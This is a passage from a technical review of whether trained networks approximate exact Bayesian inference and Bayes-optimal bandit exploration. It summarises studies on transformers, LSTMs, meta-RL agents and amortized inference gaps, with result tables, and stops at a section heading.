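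The state score alone is weak evidence, because untrained networks also do well on it. In the bandit tasks it often barely changed during training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random recurrent network gives each history its own memory state, so a translator can recover the counts even though the network doesn't use them. The share of the memory's variation in the leading directions doesn't separate trained from untrained networks either, since it was 93–98% before training and 88–97% after. The output score is more informative because it also depends on what the network does with its memory.

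### Transformers on harder inference problems

Running totals are enough for every prediction task above. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested networks on four problems that require other kinds of inference and have exact solutions.

In the first, a random table pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network receives the pairs one at a time and must predict the output for the next input. After ten pairs, the exact Bayesian prediction assigns probability 1/10 to each of the ten unused outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible tables, so the network can't memorize them. It also doesn't need to evaluate them individually, because the list of used outputs is a sufficient statistic.

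The second task is a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The network gets the movement and emission probabilities at the start of the sequence and has to track which of five states the system is probably in. At each step, the exact Bayesian first shifts its belief according to the movement probabilities, then reweights each state by how likely it was to emit the new symbol.

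In the recall task, the network reads 16 cue–target pairs and then has to give the target for one of the cues. Agarwal and colleagues compared a transformer, Mamba, an LSTM and a feedforward network on these three tasks. A transformer uses attention to look up earlier items by their content. Mamba is a newer recurrent design than the LSTM, with a more flexible memory update. The feedforward network has neither attention nor recurrence. The error in the first two columns is the average difference between the uncertainty in the network's prediction and that in the exact Bayesian prediction.

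| Network | Random table, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The LSTM does well on the table task, where it only has to collect evidence about something fixed, as in Mikulik and colleagues' tasks. It does no better than the feedforward network on the hidden-state task. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an LSTM can accumulate evidence but cannot carry a changing belief forward or retrieve a stored item by its content. They note that these results come from one training procedure, and that other initial weights or settings might narrow the gaps.

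The recall result suggests that training was at least part of the problem. An LSTM that guessed at random among the 16 targets it had just read would be right about 6% of the time. This one was right 0.5% of the time, so it had not learned even that the answer was in its input.

The ranking of the transformer and Mamba on hidden states is also sensitive to their settings. Agarwal and colleagues report another transformer of nearly the same size, with settings tuned to the task. Its error is 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table, so tuning mattered far more than the choice between these two designs. The tuned transformer's error grows to about 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long as those in training.

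A network can have the same uncertainty as an exact Bayesian and still make a different prediction. For example, if it gives heads a probability of 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.1, its uncertainty is correct but its prediction is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the transformer's full distributions with the exact Bayesian ones, and found an average divergence of about 0.001 bits on new inputs in the table task and less for hidden states.

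The fourth task is linear regression with three unknown coefficients. The network is given six examples before predicting a new value. The transformer's divergence from the exact prediction was about 0.05 bits, one sixth that of a feedforward network of the same size but much larger than on the discrete problems.

### Relations that hold across a sequence

In many sequences, what happens in one context helps predict what happens in another. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, built random sources with this property and compared transformers with a Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources and the prior but not the particular source.

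In one family, each of 64 symbols stands for a cell in an 8 × 8 grid, and the row and the column change independently. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 tables of probabilities, with 112 free parameters in total, instead of a 64 × 64 table with 4,032. When the assignment of symbols to cells was the same in every sequence, two-layer transformers stayed within 0.124 bits per symbol of the exact Bayesian predictor, and four-layer transformers within 0.05.

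The problem becomes much harder if the assignment is hidden and changes with every sequence. Feder and Urbanke tested this on a smaller grid, with 16 symbols in two rows of eight. The exact Bayesian adds up its predictions over about 259 million possible assignments, too many for any network to go through one by one. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor told the source's exact probabilities. The gap was 0.040 for eight-layer transformers and between 0.134 and 0.143 for two-layer transformers. The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian that ignores the grid, which had a gap of 0.124.

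More training helped the small networks only slightly. With four times as many sequences, the gap between a two-layer transformer and the exact Bayesian shrank from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. The gap for an eight-layer transformer more than halved, from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, when its training data doubled. This suggests a limit on what the small network can represent. It doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the eight-layer networks were also four times as wide and had almost 50 times as many parameters.

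The largest networks were least accurate in the middle of the sequence. Their gap was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols, about ten times the gap after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the posterior is hardest to approximate there. Early on, no assignment stands out, and later one has almost all the probability, but in between the Bayesian has to weigh many plausible assignments.

Feder and Urbanke then asked whether the Bayesian could predict the networks' behaviour in more specific tests. The table shows four of the comparisons, in bits.

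| Quantity | Exact Bayesian | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Saving over 256 tosses from a prior that knows the chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.8 | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra loss per symbol after the researchers shuffled the grid's labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Gain over guessing when a symbol appears for the first time | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Gain from using the order of the symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The shuffled labels are the most telling test, because training gave the transformer no direct reason to agree with the Bayesian on sequences so unlike its training data. After the shuffle, rows and columns no longer change independently. A Bayesian that is certain of the original grid cannot learn this, so it keeps predicting poorly however long the sequence. The transformer's loss was almost exactly the same. The match was looser at the start. After 32 symbols, the two-layer transformer differed from the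 Bayesian by 0.209 bits and the four-layer one by 0.062.

The third row covers sources in which every context shares the same unknown preference for certain symbols. When a symbol appears for the first time, the network has not yet seen what tends to follow it, but it can learn the shared preference from other contexts. In a control family with no shared preference, the transformer gained less than 0.0005 bits over guessing. So it had learned when evidence from other contexts is useful, and was not simply favouring frequent symbols.

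In another test, changing both the row and the column probabilities partway through a sequence raised the transformer's loss by 0.350 bits, close to twice the increase from changing just one. This is weaker evidence of Bayesian prediction than it looks. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats rows and columns separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

### From matching predictions to computing a posterior

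Two people can agree that a coin's next toss has an even chance of landing heads, yet make different predictions once they see the result. Anna is sure the coin is fair, so after one toss she still gives heads a probability of 1/2. Ben is sure the coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks both are equally likely, so after one toss he is certain that the result will repeat.

A network's belief therefore can't be determined from its prediction after one history. If its predictions matched an exact Bayesian's after every possible history, the beliefs they imply would also match. But experiments check only a sample of histories and often report averages. Feder and Urbanke write of their own results, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

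The phrase "computes a posterior" can mean two things, which need different experiments to test. It may mean that the network's predictions, taken together across possible futures, fit the correct belief about the task. It may also mean that the network stores that belief, or an equivalent statistic, and derives its predictions from it.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) tests the claim about implied beliefs. A Bayes-filtered transformer is their term for a transformer trained on sequences from randomly drawn tasks. Using a method called predictive Monte Carlo, they have the network continue a sequence from its own predictions, then infer the belief from the results.

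Suppose a network has seen 32 tosses, 5 of them heads. An exact Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next toss a 6/34 probability of heads. The program draws a toss with that probability, adds it to the sequence, gets a new prediction, and repeats this many times. An early run of heads raises later predictions, so different continuations settle at different long-run frequencies of heads. For an exact Bayesian, each of these frequencies is a random draw from the posterior over the coin's chance of heads. A histogram of many such draws has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Starting from an empty sequence gives draws from the prior instead.

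Aswadi and colleagues found that a transformer trained on coins produced histograms close to the exact prior and posterior. They then trained on small, fixed sets of tasks from three other families: sources with 12 possible outcomes, linear regression with eight coefficients, and Markov chains, where each symbol's probability depends on the one before. The correct prior in these cases contains only the training tasks. With eight tasks for the first two families and four for Markov chains, the recovered prior matched the training set. The recovered posterior also matched the exact one on sequences from the training tasks, although less clearly for Markov chains.

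The method also showed that, as the number of training tasks grew, the networks' beliefs moved away from the exact posterior for the training set and towards the posterior for the wider distribution the researchers had drawn the tasks from. For sources with 12 outcomes, this shift appeared in the sampled beliefs but not in the next-step predictions after 16 observations.

In linear regression, the network's beliefs matched neither posterior when prompts came from unfamiliar tasks. Aswadi and colleagues can't say whether the network departs from both or the method fails there. The method assumes that, as the network continues its own sequence, its predictions settle down as a Bayesian's would. One check is whether the predictions drift on average, which a Bayesian's would not. In the coin example, the next prediction rises to 7/35 with probability 6/34 and otherwise falls to 6/35, so the average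 is still 6/34. Aswadi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Falck, Wang and Holmes in which large language models failed this kind of test, but they don't run it on their own networks. Agreement with a known posterior is also a check, but the sampled histogram is hard to interpret when no known posterior is available.

Predictive Monte Carlo uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't reveal how the network computes them. Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any one layer of the transformer raised its error on the random-table task more than tenfold. On the hidden-state task, Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each state. A simple linear readout from that layer explained 40% of the variation in the exact uncertainty, compared with 0.4% for the LSTM. So information about the belief is present in Mamba and largely missing, at least in a simple form, from the LSTM,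 which failed the task. These results don't show that Mamba's predictions depend on that information.

A direct test would change the stored belief and check that the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. In the closest experiment among these four studies, a reverse translation, Mikulik and colleagues put states built from the Bayesian's counts into the LSTM. The LSTM's outputs then matched the Bayesian's on some tasks but not others.

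## Do meta-trained agents explore as a Bayes-optimal agent would?

Matching a Bayes-optimal agent's exploration is harder than matching its predictions, because an agent chooses its own data, and pulling an arm to gain information increases reward only later, if at all. Meta-trained agents still come close to the best known scores on small bandit problems. They fall behind when runs are long and there are many arms, and sometimes when they have to give up reward to get information.

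### Recurrent agents and the Gittins index

Two papers from November 2016 introduced the standard method, which uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a long series of randomly drawn bandits. The network receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. Later work often calls this form of memory-based meta-learning RL², after the title of one of the papers.

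Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a 48-unit LSTM on two-armed bandits, with each arm's success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls each, the LSTM's regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB but higher than that of the Gittins index rule. The agent did no better than chance when the reward was removed from its inputs, so it was adapting to the rewards it received. The results average the best five of 100 random choices of learning rate and discount factor, so a typical training run may do worse.

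In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) compared the trained agent with several hand-designed rules on bandits with different numbers of arms and pulls. They tuned each rule's settings for every combination. The table shows average total reward over 1,000 new bandits. The greedy rule always pulls the arm with the highest estimated success rate.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
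|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

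With 10 pulls the trained agent matches or beats every rule, with 100 it is about level with the Gittins rule, and with 500 it is behind. An agent can beat the Gittins rule without beating a Bayes-optimal agent, because the Gittins index is optimal only for an endless run with discounting. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out that a trained agent can outperform the index on short runs by exploiting sooner. Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the index.

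The largest gap, at 50 arms and 500 pulls, is about 5% of the reward. The percentage is small partly because even random pulls earn about 250. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would average about 490, so the trained agent's regret is about 51, compared with 26 for the Gittins rule.

Duan and colleagues found the same pattern in random decision processes with ten states and five actions. After 10 episodes the trained agent had earned 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of the other methods. After 100 episodes it was behind, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. The optimal score for these tasks is unknown, so the clearest evidence comes from bandits and other tiny tasks.

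### Why longer problems are harder to learn

Duan and colleagues tested whether the network could carry out a good rule with 50 arms. They ran the Gittins rule, trained the same type of network to copy its choices, and then let the network act on new bandits. It performed as well as the Gittins rule, so the network could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning had found. The loss under reinforcement learning is therefore an optimization gap, meaning that training did not find the best policy available to the network.

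Copying an expert who already knows the best arm would have produced posterior sampling. The Gittins rule, by contrast, uses only the pulls and rewards that the network also receives, so the network can reproduce its choices exactly. The test doesn't show which part of the outer loop failed. Reinforcement learning may have assigned credit poorly over 500 pulls, or it may have needed more training.

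Extra rewards can steer the outer loop towards better exploration. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) studied this in *BAMDP Shaping* using a ten-pull, two-armed bandit in which one arm pays out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. The agent doesn't know which arm is which. A success on one arm is as much evidence as a failure on the other, so both arms are equally informative and a Bayes-optimal agent never has to give up reward to learn. It always pulls the arm that looks better, and its regret is about 0.62 over the ten pulls.

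Without extra rewards, the agents tried too many arms early in training and gradually learned to try fewer. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that the outer loop initially overestimates the value of trying more arms. Some of the effect may arise simply because a policy that chooses almost at random will try both arms in nearly every run of ten pulls.

They then added a bonus equal to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. Training settled on an agent that exploits too much and never reaches the optimal regret. If the 0.1 arm happens to pay out first, the bonus keeps rewarding the agent for pulling it, regardless of later payouts. For an agent that otherwise plays sensibly, the 0.1 arm pays out first in about 6% of runs. Always staying with the first winner gives a regret of about 0.90 instead of 0.62.

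The solution is to reward changes in the count instead of the count itself. If φ(h) is the count after history h, and γ is the discount factor, the bonus at step t is

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1}).$$

When these bonuses are added up over a run, the intermediate φ values cancel, leaving only the starting value and a final term. Discounting shrinks the final term to zero in an endless run, and in a run that ends, the potential has to return to zero at the end. The agent's choices therefore can't affect its total bonus. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to leave the Bayes-optimal policy optimal in every such problem. In their experiment, agents with this bonus learned to exploit sooner than agents without one, and still converged to the optimal strategy. The theorem covers only which policy is optimal, so it doesn't guarantee that training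 will reach that policy.

### When information costs reward

Wang and colleagues included a task in which exploring means giving up immediate reward. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and this reward identifies the best arm, so 0.3 means that arm 3 is best. The agent gets five pulls. On average, searching through the ten arms yields 11, while pulling the informative arm first yields 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. The trained agent learned to pull the informative arm once and then the best arm. Thompson sampling searched through the ten arms, even with the correct prior, because it never picks an arm that cannot be the best.

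The researchers had made this task easier by supplying the reward in one-hot form, as a list with a separate slot for each possible value. This meant the network did not have to work out from a single number which arm to pull next. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) removed that help in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. Their standard RL² agent learned to give up some reward by pulling the informative arm first, but it did not use the information consistently.

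Kuo and colleagues suspected that reward alone was too weak a signal for learning what to remember. They instead trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward. This network compresses the history into a small set of numbers that represent a belief. A separate policy network chooses actions from those numbers, and only this network is trained to maximise reward. The agent learned the Bayes-optimal policy on the informative-arm task.

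They compared the two agents on six types of task with known solutions. Both came close to the optimal return on ordinary two-armed bandits, on bandits whose arms change over time, and on a task with a hidden goal on a track. The agents differed again in the hardest version of the Tiger problem, where only the predictive agent approached the optimal return. In this problem, one of two doors hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other a treasure (+10). Before opening a door, the agent can listen for a hint (−1). Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 91% sure that it is safe. If hints are right 80% of the time, the agent needs two more hints in favour of one door than the other, and at 70% it needs three. In the hardest version, hints are right only 70% of the time and the tiger can move, so old hints gradually become less informative.

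The predictive agent's compressed belief was also closer to the exact Bayesian belief, even on tasks where both agents earned the same reward. Kuo and colleagues tested this with the translation method that Mikulik and colleagues had applied to their small bandits. Also training the recurrent network on the reward signal did not improve the match, which suggests that prediction was responsible for the improvement. The predictive agent kept its advantage when the hints became more accurate than in training. Both agents trained on 70% hints in the dynamic Tiger problem, and when the accuracy rose to 80%, the predictive agent averaged −15.9 and the standard agent −25.6.

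To keep the designs comparable, Kuo and colleagues gave the standard agent the same narrow layer between its memory and its choices, which may have made the informative-arm task harder for a network that learned from reward alone. However, *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an independent reason to doubt the beliefs of standard recurrent agents. It used an approximation that turns the memory into a probability distribution over tasks, and found estimates that were overconfident and did not stabilise.

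### Greedy agents that appear to explore

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for an agent to explore without explicit encouragement: tasks that repeat, a memory that spans episodes, and training that credits early actions with later rewards. They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to act as the agent by estimating the value of each action. Each three-armed bandit lasted for a random number of episodes, 30 on average. They scored agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the performance of an agent that knows the best arm.

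The trained agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When a bandit lasted only one episode on average, the score fell to 0.04 because the agent had nothing useful to remember. Cutting the memory from 1,024 to 32 tokens lowered the score to −0.05. Both results fit the theory. Surprisingly, the agent still appeared to explore after all credit across episodes was removed, so that the network learned only the immediate reward of each arm. It did about as well as it had with that credit.

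Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the transformer's value estimates vary with the details of its context in a way that resembles random samples. Picking the highest estimate would then approximate Thompson sampling. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and say they have no theoretical proof of it.

A simpler explanation is that this bandit hardly requires deliberate exploration. With uniform priors, a failure on the first pull lowers an arm's estimated success rate from 1/2 to 1/3, so a greedy agent moves on to another arm and tries several without placing any value on information. In the five-armed bandits tested by Duan and colleagues, the greedy rule earned 6.6 over 10 pulls, against 5.7 for Thompson sampling, and the two were practically equal over 100 pulls. The greedy rule was clearly worse only at 500 pulls. An agent that learns only to maximise immediate reward could therefore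 match Thompson sampling over about 30 pulls without sampling from a posterior.

The evidence for pseudo-Thompson sampling doesn't distinguish it from greedy choice. Rentschler and Roberts ran many trials on the same bandit, filling the agent's context with different random play each time, and found that the agent's choices varied a lot at first and less later. A greedy agent would show this pattern too, because different early evidence would lead it to different arms, and the evidence becomes more alike across trials as pulls accumulate.

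The training data also matter. Rentschler and Roberts trained the network on runs generated by a random policy, so the data included results from every arm without the network having to choose to explore. This avoids the problem of an agent that stops exploring before it has learned to use what it finds. A better test of the third condition is a task where the informative action looks worse at first, such as a choice between a known arm paying 0.55 and an unknown arm that a greedy agent never tries.

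Their own gridworld experiment comes closer to such a test. The agent has to find a goal on a small map with holes, and the map stays the same for several episodes. The agent scored 0.67 with credit across episodes and 0.41 without it. So, as the two researchers acknowledge, credit for later rewards does help when finding the goal takes several steps.

### Lower regret and lost arms

If a greedy rule can do so well on average, a good average is weak evidence of good exploration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in language models in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, using 50 pulls in training and 300 in testing. The prompt listed each arm's pull count and average reward, so the model didn't have to remember anything.

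They used four kinds of training. The first trained the model on the bandit's rewards, and the second rewarded it with a score for how close the chosen arm's true average was to the best arm's. In the third, the model learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations, and in the fourth it received a reward whenever its choice matched UCB's. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, before and after each kind of training, and for three fixed rules, on 64 test bandits of the type used in training. The last column counts runs in which the agent never chose the best arm from pull 150 onwards.

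| Agent | Average reward per pull | Share of pulls on the best arm | Runs that lost the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Bandit's own rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 |
| Score based on true averages | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 |
| UCB worked examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| Reward for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 |
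| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |

Training raised the average reward, but it also produced runs in which the model permanently stopped choosing the best arm. The model that chose the best arm most often overall was also the trained model that most often abandoned it. Chen and colleagues found that the share of pulls on the best arm was spread around a middle value before training but had two peaks afterwards, with the model choosing the best arm almost always in some runs and very rarely in others.

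An average can hide this over a short horizon, because a few very bad runs add little to it. Suppose a careful agent has a regret of 30 in every run of 300 pulls. A hasty agent has a regret of 10 in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it settles on an arm that gives 0.5 less reward per pull than the best arm, for a regret of 150. The hasty agent looks better because its average regret is 24. Over 3,000 pulls, the bad run has a regret of 1,500 and the hasty agent's average rises to 159. The careful agent's regret might still be below 50 if it explores less and less over time.

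Even a Bayes-optimal agent sometimes loses the best arm. In the two-pull example, it returns to the known arm after one failure, and in about 10% of all runs the arm it gives up on is the better one. Chen and colleagues compare the trained models with UCB and Thompson sampling, which leaves open whether the models lose the best arm more often than a Bayes-optimal agent would over the same 300 pulls.

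The counts are also small. The difference between six lost runs and UCB's three could easily be chance, although the difference between six and the untrained model's zero is less likely to be. The untrained model's zero isn't a sign of skill. It chose the arm that looked best only 65% of the time, so it kept returning to every arm partly because its choices were erratic.

The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence of a real flaw. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the model rewarded for matching it wrote down a slightly different bonus in 98% of its explanations:

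$$\text{UCB: } C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}\qquad\qquad \text{Learned: } C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N+1)}{N}}$$

Here t is the total number of pulls so far, N is the number of pulls of that arm, and C is 0.5. Under UCB, the bonus for a neglected arm grows with t, so the agent eventually tries it again. An arm with two pulls has a bonus of 0.61 after 20 total pulls and 0.84 after 300. Under the learned formula its bonus stays at 0.37, so a good arm that starts badly may never be pulled again. When the model departed from its formula, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

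Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward for matching the teacher. Even in the first 50 pulls, UCB picks the arm with the highest observed average 83% of the time, so a model can earn most of the reward by being greedy. Few training steps show it when to do something else. The smaller model did not improve with rewards based on the arms' true averages, but it did with UCB as a teacher. Similarly, the recurrent network of Duan and colleagues could copy a rule that it had not found through reinforcement learning.

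## Why does an amortized answer fall short of exact inference?

A trained network answers every new case with one pass through the same function, and its answer can differ from the exact one for three reasons. The network's output format may be unable to express the exact answer (the approximation gap). A single function may be unable to give the best answer for every case (the amortization gap). Training may also fail to find the best function the network can represent (the optimization gap). For example, the recurrent network could copy the Gittins rule but did not learn an equally good policy through reinforcement learning.

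### Splitting the loss

Let ℓ(x, q) be the extra loss from giving answer q in case x instead of the exact answer. Q is the set of answers the output can express, F is the set of functions the network can represent, and f̂ is the function that training produced. The average extra loss is the sum of three terms, none of which can be negative:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x,\hat f(x))=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\min_{q\in Q}\ell(x,q)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\min_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x,f(x))-\mathbb{E}\min_{q\in Q}\ell(x,q)}_{\text{amortization}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x,\hat f(x))-\min_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x,f(x))}_{\text{optimization}}$$

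The distinction between approximation and amortization comes from variational inference. These methods pick a simple type of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and adjust its settings until it is as close as possible to the exact posterior. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured the approximation gap and the amortization gap in a model made of two networks. One network generates an image from a short list of hidden numbers. The other, the encoder, takes an image and returns a Gaussian distribution over the hidden numbers that could have produced it.

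The researchers set the encoder aside and optimized a separate Gaussian for each image, stopping after ten checks, 100 steps apart, without improvement. The amortization gap is the improvement over the encoder's answer. The approximation gap is the remaining distance between the best Gaussian and the exact posterior, which they estimated by lengthy sampling. The results are in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

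| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

Amortization accounts for a larger share of the loss on harder images. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units cut the amortization gap to 1.11 nats for digits and 3.09 for clothing, but did not reduce the approximation gap. Larger encoders also overfitted, so their answers were less reliable on new images.

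Cremer and colleagues compared the separate Gaussians with the trained encoder's answers, so their amortization figures include any optimization gap. This may matter in practice. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) points out that training runs have limited simulations, computing power and time, and that even the best network they produce can differ systematically from the exact posterior.

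### One answer for two cases

An amortization gap can arise without any fault in training. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that a coin's next toss will be heads, but receives only the observed frequency of heads. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the exact probability is 2/3 after one head in one toss and 11/12 after ten heads in ten tosses. The observed frequency is 100% in both cases, so the predictor has to give the same answer for both.

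If the two cases are equally common, the best shared answer is the midpoint, about 0.79. The extra loss is 0.042 nats after one toss and 0.058 after ten, or 0.05 on average. The predictor could output either 2/3 or 11/12, so there is no approximation gap, and 0.79 is the best shared answer, so there is no optimization gap. All of the loss comes from amortization, so a larger network would not help, but adding the number of tosses to the input would remove it.

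A shared answer loses most on rare cases. If the one-toss case is nine times as common as the ten-toss case, the best shared answer falls to about 0.69. The extra loss is 0.0014 nats in the common case and 0.149 in the rare one, about a hundred times as much. The average score can therefore be good even when the answer to a particular case is poor.

Margossian and Blei (2023) generalize the principle behind the coin example in *Amortized Variational Inference*. A shared function can match separately fitted answers only if cases with the same input always need the same answer. They prove that this condition generally holds for models in which each hidden quantity affects only its own observation and shared parameters link the cases. Exam results fit this description if each student's ability affects only that student's score.

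In other models the function needs more input. For example, if each hidden value in a time series depends on the previous observation, the function needs the two latest observations. For hidden Markov models, Margossian and Blei find that giving the function more observations does not close the gap. Their result concerns one function applied separately to each hidden state, so it does not rule out an accurate network with memory that reads the sequence in order, and the tuned transformer of Agarwal and colleagues tracked uncertainty about hidden states almost exactly.

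Designers leave out relevant inputs in practice. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists published sequence models whose inference networks receive only part of the information their answers depend on.

### What a cheaper calculation loses

A network that receives every relevant input may still lose information while processing it. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyses this for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Given n measured points on a curve, a Gaussian process gives exact predictions with exact error bars, but computing them takes time proportional to n³. A neural process is a network that learns to make these predictions in time proportional to n. It converts each point into a list of numbers and averages the lists.

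The average discards the products of the numbers within each list, which the exact error bars depend on. In the simplest version of the problem, with informative data, this causes a loss of about 1/(8n) nats for n data points, or 0.0125 nats for ten. Averaging the products as well makes the loss shrink like 1/n².

Another source of error does not go away with more data. The exact error bars depend only on where the measurements were taken, but the network's also depend on the measured values. Young proves an upper bound on this effect that includes a term that stays constant as the number of points grows. Calculating the error bars from the locations alone fixes this.

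### Why no fixed amount of computation is always enough

Some inference problems need more computation than any single pass provides. For example, if fair coin flips set the yes-or-no variables in a logical formula, the probability that the formula is true is above zero exactly when some setting makes it true. A program that could always calculate this probability would therefore solve satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. Every known method for satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case.

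Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies among uncertain quantities, is NP-hard in general. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate answer is NP-hard.

Longer training doesn't get around this. The work a transformer does per answer grows only polynomially with the length of its input. If networks of polynomial size could answer all these questions, however long they were trained, satisfiability would have polynomial-size circuits, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The resulting loss is an amortization gap, because the right answer is a single number that the network's output can represent.

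Choosing actions is at least as hard as inference. For example, an agent deciding whether to bet on a hidden formula has to know whether the formula's probability justifies the odds. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning with a partly hidden state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably much harder ones. A Bayes-adaptive decision process is a planning problem of this kind, with the task as the hidden part of the state.

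These hardness results all concern the worst case. A coin predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, and a task distribution may contain only easy problems. The results are therefore compatible with the nearly exact networks found on small tasks, but they make it very unlikely that one network could be exact on every problem.

### In-context inference compared with sampling

In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to read a dataset and produce samples from the posterior over a statistical model's parameters. They trained a separate transformer for each version of a model, using simulated pairs of parameters and datasets.

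The researchers used the exact posterior as the reference where a formula for it exists, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo otherwise. This method starts afresh on each dataset and moves among parameter values so that, over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They also ran variational methods, which fit a separate distribution to each dataset.

To compare the methods, they trained a classifier to tell each method's samples from the reference samples. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. The table shows averages over 50 simulated and 17 real datasets.

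| Statistical model | Data | In-context transformer | Best variational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression models | Simulated | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| Regression models | Real | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | Simulated | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| Factor analysis | Real | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Mixtures of Gaussians | Simulated | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Mixtures of Gaussians | Real | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The variational methods score worse than the transformer even though they optimize for each dataset and so have no amortization gap. Most of them can express only a Gaussian, so they have a large approximation gap when the posterior has two peaks, as it often does for mixtures. The transformer's output can take almost any shape, and its amortization gap was evidently smaller than the error of fitting a simple shape to each dataset.

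The transformer's advantage depends on the measure and the size of the problem. On real data for factor analysis, the transformer scored 0.583 on a different measure of distance, while the best variational method scored 0.251. Reuter and colleagues suspect that this gap may come from numerical problems in the measure. With 20 or 50 unknown parameters, the transformer was no better than the alternatives. Once trained, it was always faster than sampling, but training took far more computation than sampling would have needed for these datasets.

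Sharing a network across more model variants adds some error. *CogFormer* (2026) compares networks that cover many variants of a cognitive model with a network trained on a single variant. The wider networks' typical errors in the estimated parameters were within about 15% of the single-variant network's. They were less accurate about how the parameters vary together, but more training simulations reduced this difference, so at least part of it came from too little training.

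### Refining the answer at test time

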